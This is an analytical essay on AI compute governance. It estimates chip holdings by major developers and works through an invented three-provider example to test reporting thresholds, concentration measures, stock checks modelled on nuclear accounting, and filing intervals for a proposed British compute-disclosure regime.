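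A single large lease is harder to detect. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX in May 2026, it gained about 280,000 H100e, nearly half of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. But the interval for Anthropic's usage at the end of 2025 is about 875,000 H100e wide. If the two companies had kept the lease secret, the change could easily have fallen within that interval, and outsiders would probably have kept attributing the chips to SpaceXAI.

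Satellite images would not have shown who was using the chips, because a building looks the same from above whoever rents the chips inside. They also cover only part of the market. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says its database of sites included an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026.

### Anthropic's figures on training

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to carry out tasks.

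This bears only partly on the size of Anthropic's fleet, because the fleet estimate comes from electricity and spending, not from training runs. A training run also uses very little of what a large fleet can do in a year. Suppose Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e ran at 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers. The time they would need for 10^26 operations is:

10^26 ÷ (1.19 million × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 212,000 seconds, or about two and a half days

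Anthropic could have trained the same models with a fleet half or twice the size, since it also uses compute for experiments, other models and users. But Kaplan's statement shows that outside estimates about a secretive company can all be wrong in the same direction, and the estimate of Anthropic's fleet also relies on thin evidence.

The statement also strengthens the case for reports on capacity, which don't depend on guessing how many operations a dangerous model will need. The American plan required a report on any training run above 10^26 operations, so it would have missed most of these models. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, has said the company now favours a threshold of 10^25, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

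### What returns would add

Google knows how much compute DeepMind gets, but outsiders can only estimate it. DeepMind probably had between 32% and 67% of Google's working chips, or 1.1 to 2.3 million H100e out of 3.4 million. A report from Google that treated DeepMind as a recipient would replace that range with a single figure. It would have to specify the unit, since the finance chief's "half" could refer to chips, electricity or money. The same kind of report from Meta would show how much compute goes to its laboratory and how much to choosing advertisements.

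Returns would also need a rule for compute that cloud companies use to host developers' models, as Microsoft does when it runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers. Epoch AI follows the companies' accounts. It counts such compute in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for it, but leaves it out of OpenAI's because OpenAI doesn't. Including or excluding this compute can change a developer's total by 10 to 25%. The British bill doesn't say whether the recipient is the developer or the customer who uses the model. If the purpose is to find out who could train a dangerous system, it would make sense to list this compute separately, since the developer may be unable to switch it to training.

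The largest gap in Epoch AI's estimates is in the chips owned by private companies. About a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's chips belongs to owners that Epoch AI can't fully break down, many of them neoclouds that don't publish accounts. That is more than 3 million H100e, or nearly twice what OpenAI uses. Reports from the larger private companies would show how much computing power each has and who its main customers are.

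Officials could also compare returns with chip makers' sales records to look for missing chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e to mainland China in 2024 and 2025. It also mentions an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. A provider could hide such a gap by filing a false return, but an inspector could check by counting the chips.

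### How concentrated is compute?

There are at least dozens of neoclouds, according to Epoch AI, so a start-up that wants a few hundred GPUs probably has plenty of choice. A developer that wants 300,000 H100e has only a few companies to ask, because few providers are that large. A count of providers treats Google, with 5 million H100e, the same as a company with a few thousand. CoreWeave, by far the largest neocloud, owned only about 4% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It has cited an estimate that it was bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined.

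Estimates of who uses the chips are better evidence against concentration. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the five best-supplied developers together used less than half of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. The medians published in September add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the total if 16 million were in operation. If new chips take longer to install than this assumes, the total could be as low as 12 million and the share higher, although the estimates for Google and Meta would also fall.

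The 71% and the 38% are compatible because the big owners rent some chips to many customers and use others for search, advertising and similar products. The 38% is more relevant to concerns about who could train the most powerful models, while the 71% is more relevant to concerns about who can cut customers off.

Use may become more concentrated. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples. Their combined share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five.

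## A worked example: three providers, two returns

A return would replace estimates like Epoch AI's with the providers' own figures, but a badly designed one could leave out a customer four times as large as one it names. An invented market shows how this can happen and how to prevent it. Provider A has 1,000,000 H100e, B has 600,000 and C has 400,000. Each files a return every six months and must name any recipient with more than 10% of its capacity. At first, all the chips are working and no provider uses its own.

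| Customer | At A | At B | At C | Total | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90,000 (9%) | 54,000 (9%) | 36,000 (9%) | 180,000 | 9% |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 45,000 (11.25%) | 45,000 | 2.25% |
| Z | 150,000 (15%) | 0 | 0 | 150,000 | 7.5% |
| All others, none with more than 2% of any provider | 760,000 | 546,000 | 319,000 | 1,625,000 | 81.25% |

### What the form would ask

The British draft requires only a total, the shares of large recipients and any material change. A more useful form would have the fields below, shown with A's first entries.

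| Field | A's first entry | Reason for asking |
|---|---|---|
| Chips of each type at each site | 317,800 H100s at two sites, 300,000 B200s at a third | An inspector can count chips, and the regulator can convert every provider's chips to H100e in the same way. |
| Chips installed, and chips usable | All installed and usable | Chips that are waiting for power make the total larger and every customer's share smaller. |
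| Own use | None | Without this field, a provider's own laboratory is mixed up with idle chips and small customers. |
| Each large recipient: name, group, amount, highest amount since the last return, notice period | Z, no parent company, 150,000 H100e, same highest amount, 90 days | A share alone doesn't show how many chips the recipient has or how soon it could lose them. |
| Contracted future capacity | Nothing further for Z | A contract can reveal a shift before the chips arrive. |
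| Capacity rented from other providers or supplied to resellers | None | Two providers might otherwise count the same chips. |
| Chips added and retired | None, as this is the first return | The regulator can check the new total against the old one. |

The site field also lets the regulator separate British capacity from the rest, whichever of the two the law turns out to mean.

### The customer that no return names

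A's return lists Z, C's lists Y, and B's lists no one. X has four times as many chips as Y but isn't listed in any of them, because it has only 9% of each provider's chips. If X could use all its chips together at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, it could carry out 10^26 operations in about 16 days. Linking chips at three companies would slow it down, but a regulator would still want to know about X.

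The same thing can happen with any threshold. Call the prescribed proportion p, the providers' capacities N₁, N₂ and so on, and a recipient's holdings h₁, h₂ and so on. ControlAI's draft lists a recipient only if its share "exceeds" the proportion, so a recipient that appears on no return must satisfy:

h₁ ≤ p × N₁, h₂ ≤ p × N₂, and so on for every provider

Adding these up gives:

h₁ + h₂ + … ≤ p × (N₁ + N₂ + …)

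The recipient can therefore hold as much as p of the whole market without being named, by taking exactly p from every provider. If p is 10%, that is 200,000 H100e. A customer that rents only from C would be named at just over 40,000 H100e.

The proof also shows that anyone with more than p of the market must appear on at least one return, provided that every provider files and the regulator knows which recipients belong together. If a group rents through k affiliates that nobody has linked, each can hold up to p without appearing on a return, so the group can hold up to k × p. Three such affiliates could hold 600,000 H100e between them, and ten could hold the entire market.

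To be sure of seeing any group with a share m of the market, even one split into k parts, a regulator has to set the proportion p no higher than m ÷ k. For a group with 5% of the market and five affiliates, p could be no higher than 1%.

The well-known thresholds in merger law are far too high for this purpose. The British "share of supply" test uses 25%, and the Solicitors Journal's *Merger reform signals procedural shift, not enforcement retreat* reports that ministers' proposed reforms would limit the ways of measuring that share to a fixed list that includes capacity. If the return used 25%, one customer could hold 500,000 H100e, a quarter of this market, without any provider naming it. The proposed reforms also suggest a shareholding of at least 15% as one sign that an investor has "material influence" over a company. That figure is more useful for the group field, where the form could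 ask recipients to declare stakes of 15% or more.

### Measuring concentration from an incomplete list

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squares of all the market shares, and it runs from nearly zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000, for a monopoly. The index for the three providers is:

50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800

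According to the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy*, calculates 1,410 for the real cloud market, which is about as concentrated as a market of seven equal firms. That figure uses revenue shares as a stand-in for installed capacity, which returns would report directly.

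The index is harder to calculate for recipients, because the returns name only some of them. It is still possible to work out a range. The lowest possible value is the sum of the squares of the listed shares. Every unlisted share s is at most p, so s² is at most p × s. If U is the combined share of all the unlisted recipients, their squares therefore add up to at most p × U:

sum of listed squares ≤ index ≤ sum of listed squares + p × U

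The table applies this to A's customers at two thresholds.

| Proportion | Customers A names | Unlisted share | Lowest index | Highest index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Z | 85% | 15² = 225 | 225 + 10 × 85 = 1,075 |
| 2% | Z and X | 76% | 15² + 9² = 306 | 306 + 2 × 76 = 458 |

Adding one more name to the list shrinks the range from 850 points to 152. Both ranges lie well below 1,800, so the 10% return is enough to show that A's customers are not highly concentrated by the American standard, but it can't reveal X.

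*Concentration in the mobile operating systems market* (Naldi, 2016) uses a similar method for phone software, where only the largest shares were known. It assumes that no unlisted share is larger than the smallest listed one. For A at the 10% threshold, the smallest listed share is Z's 15%, so the highest possible index would be 1,450. A legal threshold gives a tighter upper limit because it rules out unlisted shares between 10% and 15%.

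Naldi's highest and lowest values were never more than 3.5% apart, because the named systems had nearly the whole market. Naldi and Flamini (2014) point out in *Interval estimation of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index under incomplete market information* that the range gets wider as the known shares cover less of the market. At 10%, A's list covers only 15% of its capacity. Akimitsu leaves out the squares of unlisted firms and reports the lowest value, which is reasonable if readers know it is a minimum.

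For all three providers together, the regulator also has to allow for small holdings by customers it already knows about. Z has 7.5% of the market through A, but it could also have up to 10% of each of B and C, which would bring its share to as much as 12.5%. Y could have as much as 10.25%. The index for the whole market could then be anywhere from 61 to 1,034. With a 2% threshold, the range would be 142 to 325.

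The index also depends on who counts as one recipient. According to the Department of Justice, a merger between firms with shares a and b adds 2ab to the index. If X bought Z, that would be:

2 × 9 × 7.5 = 135 points

The guidelines treat a rise of more than 100 points as significant, although they presume harm only if the market's index is also above 1,800 or the merged firm has more than 30% of the market. A regulator with only the 10% returns could not do this calculation, because it would not know that X existed. Akimitsu gives a more extreme example of grouping, in which the index for organisations that produce leading AI models is near 500 when each counts separately but above 5,000 when they are grouped by country.

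### Six months later

By the second return, A has doubled its capacity to 2,000,000 H100e. X has rented another 60,000 from A. B, C, Y and Z have not changed.

| Customer | H100e, first return | H100e, second return | Market share, first | Market share, second | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 180,000 | 240,000 | 9% | 8% | −1 |
| Y | 45,000 | 45,000 | 2.25% | 1.5% | −0.75 |
| Z | 150,000 | 150,000 | 7.5% | 5% | −2.5 |
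| All others | 1,625,000 | 2,565,000 | 81.25% | 85.5% | +4.25 |

A names no recipients in its second return, because X and Z now each have 150,000 H100e there, or 7.5% of A's capacity. The two returns are consistent with Z having anything from none to 200,000 H100e at A, but an official who compared them might conclude from Z's absence that it had given up its chips.

A common way to measure how much a distribution has shifted is to add up the changes in share, ignoring the minus signs, and halve the result:

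(1 + 0.75 + 2.5 + 4.25) ÷ 2 = 4.25%

This is the smallest share of the market that would have to move from those who lost share to those who gained it. It is misleading here because nobody lost any chips. X appears among the losers because its compute grew by 33% while the market grew by 50%.

Treating all the other customers as one also hides any shift among them. Suppose A had set up its own laboratory and given it all the remaining 940,000 new H100e. The laboratory's market share would have risen from zero to 31.3%, and the measure would be 31.3% instead of 4.25%. A regulator would see this only if providers had to report their own use.

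Reporting amounts avoids both the false loss and the false impression about X. The regulator can add up the gains and losses in H100e separately and take the smaller total, which is the minimum amount of compute that has passed from one recipient to another. Here the gains are 1,000,000 and the losses are zero, so the minimum is zero and the whole change comes from new chips. When Anthropic leased Colossus 1 from SpaceX, about 280,000 H100e changed hands without any new chips, so the gains and losses would each have been about 280,000. The regulator would ask who got the new chips in A's case, and why the existing chips moved in SpaceX's case.

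The second return also depends on what counts as capacity. If 600,000 of A's new H100e are still waiting for electricity, its usable capacity is 1,400,000. X and Z then have 10.7% each, so A would have to name both, whereas it would name neither if it used installed capacity. Usable capacity is the better basis for shares because nobody can train a model on chips that have no power. The regulator still needs the installed figure to check A's purchases.

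### Four ways to fix the list

The table shows how several changes to the rules would have worked.

| Rule | Shows X in the first return? | Still shows Z in the second? | Shows X's extra 60,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of capacity | No | No | No |
| 2% of capacity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More than 30,000 H100e | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10%, but recipients stay listed for four more returns | No | Yes | No |
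| 10%, and the regulator adds up the three returns | No | No | No |
| The regulator adds up all three registers of recipients | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lowering the proportion to 2% is the simplest fix, and it would add little reporting: the three providers' first returns would contain five entries in total instead of two. But it would only postpone the problem. If A's capacity doubled twice more, Z's unchanged 150,000 H100e would be 1.9% of it and would drop out of A's return again. At A's present rate of growth, that would take a year.

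A fixed amount doesn't have this weakness. At 40% of peak speed, 30,000 H100e would need about 97 days to carry out 10^26 operations, so a threshold at that level would catch customers that could do so within about three months. It is weaker against a customer that uses many small providers. An unlisted customer could hold at most 90,000 H100e across three providers, but up to 600,000 across twenty. The best rule is therefore to name any recipient that passes the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount, as British banks must do with their exposures. The British bill allows only proportions, so ministers would have to set A's threshold at 3% and then halve it when A's capacity doubled.

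A fixed amount also needs regular review. Greenberg Traurig's *2026 HSR Merger Notification Thresholds and Fees Announced* (2026) describes how the United States updates its dollar thresholds for reporting mergers every year, in line with the size of the economy. Tying the compute threshold to total supply in the same way would be a mistake, because a customer like Z that stayed the same size would again fall below it as the market grew. It would make more sense to base the amount on what a customer could do with the chips and lower it as training methods improve, although the list would then get longer every year.

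Continued listing solves a narrower problem. A would report Z's 150,000 H100e in both returns, so the regulator would see that Z had not given up any capacity. A variation is to add recipients at 10% and remove them only at 5%. That would also have kept Z on the list, but only until A's capacity doubled again and Z's share fell to 3.75%. Neither version reveals a customer that was never on the list.

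Adding up the returns does not reveal X, because its entries are blank at all three providers. It does help with Z if the regulator also asks B and C about any recipient that A has named. The returns alone show only that Z had between 150,000 and 250,000 H100e in the first period, and short replies from B and C would establish the total. Adding up the full registers does reveal X, unless it rents through a different subsidiary at each provider.

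The field for future contracts could have given the earliest warning. Suppose X had already signed for its extra 60,000 H100e before the first return. Its present and contracted compute at A would have been 150,000 H100e, or 15% of A's capacity at the time. If the threshold applied to that sum, A would have named X six months earlier, provided it divided by its present capacity. If A instead divided by the 2,000,000 H100e it expected to have, X's share would be 7.5% and A would not have to name it.

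### Checking the chips against the sellers' records

All these rules assume that the providers' totals are right. Nuclear inspectors have a standard way to check a stock. The IAEA, the international agency that checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material, calculates "material unaccounted for" as:

opening stock + increases − decreases − closing stock

For powders and liquids, the result is rarely exactly zero because no measurement is perfect. For items that people can count, it should be zero, and the IAEA treats any other result as a problem to investigate. AI chips are countable items. A's second return might look like this:

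| | H100s | B200s | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 317,800 | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Added | 0 | 460,000 | 1,046,040 |
| Retired | 46,040 | 0 | 46,040 |
| Closing stock | 271,760 | 760,000 | 2,000,000 |

The figures balance, but A supplied all of them. Suppose the sellers' records show that they shipped 475,000 B200s to A. The missing 15,000 chips equal about 34,000 H100e, which is more than the fixed threshold of 30,000. They might still be in transit, or A might have resold them, sent them to an undeclared site or miscounted.

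The IAEA deals with the first possibility by matching each shipment with a receipt and sending countries a list of the results twice a year. A compute regulator could do the same, and a gap that remained at the next return would be much more suspicious than a new one.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a check of this kind. National authorities would get complete sales records for the previous few years from chip makers, distributors and server makers, and compare them with the clusters that companies had declared. International inspectors would look at only a sample, which would protect some commercial secrets.

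Matching every chip would be difficult because many pass through server makers and resellers in several countries. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers it infeasible to follow the full paper trail of every chip. It recommends tracing a random sample through contracts, shipping documents and the records of the data centre that received them. The sample can be surprisingly small. In A's case 3.2% of the shipped chips are missing, so the chance that a random sample of 94 includes at least one of them is:

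1 − (1 − 0.0316)^94 ≈ 95%

This assumes that an auditor can recognise a missing chip, which forged paperwork might prevent. Inspecting the 94 chips in person would be safer. Detecting a smaller gap would also require a larger sample. If 1,500 chips were missing instead of 15,000, the auditor would need to trace nearly 950.

A second check is to add up the uses a provider reports for its chips. A's register should contain 150,000 H100e for Z, 90,000 for X and 760,000 for everyone else, for a total of 1,000,000. If the entries came to 950,000, A would have to explain who had the other 50,000 or show that they were idle.

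*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a more ambitious version called compute accounting, in which data centres account for the work their chips have done to show that too little capacity was left for a secret training run. One difficulty is that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a company might declare a training run of 10^25 operations when its chips had performed 1.5 × 10^25. Adding up the chips assigned to each customer avoids this problem but provides less information about what the customers did with them.

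Stock checks wouldn't have revealed X, because all its chips were where A, B and C said they were. These checks test whether the reported total is accurate, while which recipients are named depends on the threshold.

### How small a change can the regulator detect?

*MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman 2024), a manual for nuclear accounting software, notes that counting is the only measurement that can be completely accurate. If A reports how many chips of each type Z has, the regulator can detect a change of one chip. But some providers might report average use over a period, or estimate a customer's share of a pool of chips that several customers use in turn, and those figures would have errors.

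Suppose each reported amount has a standard error of 5%, which means that about two-thirds of reports are within 5% of the truth. If the errors in two returns are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is:

√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1%

Jaech's *Control Charts for MUF's* says that nuclear accountants commonly treat a discrepancy as significant if it is more than twice its standard error. The smallest significant change is therefore about 14%, or roughly 21,000 H100e for Z.

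Even this is optimistic. If Z's holding really rose by 14%, random errors would push the reported rise below the limit about half the time. The holding would have to rise by about 26%, or 39,000 H100e, for the regulator to have a 95% chance of noticing. Random errors would also make about two of every 100 recipients with unchanged holdings appear to have made a significant gain.

Some errors are less harmful because they repeat. Shoman distinguishes random errors, which differ each time, from systematic ones, such as a badly calibrated instrument that always reads 4% too high. Suppose Z's 5% error consists of a random error of 3% and a systematic error of 4% (the squares add up, since 3² + 4² = 5²). If Z's holding stays about the same size, the systematic part cancels out when the regulator subtracts one return from the other:

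2 × √(3² + 3²) ≈ 8.5%

The regulator could then detect a change of 8.5% instead of 14%. This works only if A uses the same method both times or restates its earlier return.

Comparing each return only with the previous one can miss slow changes. A customer whose compute grew by 10% every quarter would never exceed the 14% limit between returns, but would have 46% more compute after a year. The British draft asks about changes "since the last return", so a provider could truthfully report no significant change four times in a row. The regulator should also compare each return with the one from a year earlier.

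### How often to file

Suppose a provider's fleet quadruples in a year at a steady rate, roughly as A's would if it kept doubling every six months. The table shows how out of date the latest return would be on the day before the next one, and which customers would drop off the list without losing any chips.

| Interval | Growth between returns | Part of the current fleet missing from the latest return | An unchanged customer drops off if its share was |
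|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 1.41 times | 29% | 14.1% or less |
| Half-yearly | 2 times | 50% | 20% or less |
| Yearly | 4 times | 75% | 40% or less |

The missing part is larger in practice because companies need time to prepare a return. With a month's delay, a quarterly return would be up to four months old and miss up to 37% of the fleet. A yearly return would miss up to 78%.

With yearly returns, a customer could have 40% of a provider's chips, keep all of them and still not appear in the next return, because the provider's growth had pushed the customer's share below the threshold. Yearly filing therefore seems too slow for a market growing this fast, at least with a percentage threshold. Quarterly filing would be much better.

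More frequent returns don't necessarily make small discrepancies easier to detect, however. Shoman describes work by Avenhaus and Jaech on whether more frequent stock checks help inspectors find missing nuclear material. They found that the most powerful test for a loss spread over a fixed period uses only the total for that period. Extra checks during the period do not improve the test, and can make detection less likely if inspectors test each short period separately. Frequent checks can reveal a loss sooner, though, while an inspector who waits for the yearly total may learn of it many months after it happened. *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, tries to quantify the benefits of near-real-time accounting rather than assuming them. A compute regulator could get both the speed and the more powerful test by collecting quarterly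 returns and testing the cumulative figures as well as the latest ones.

No practical filing interval would catch every short rental. A customer renting 300,000 of A's original 1,000,000 H100e and running them at 40% of peak speed could carry out 10^26 operations in about ten days, then give the chips back long before a quarterly return was due. The field for the highest amount since the last return would show the rental afterwards. To learn about it in time, the regulator would need immediate notices like those that banks give. A rule requiring providers to report, within a few days, any change of more than 50,000 H100e would have caught both this rental and X's extra 60,000 at A.
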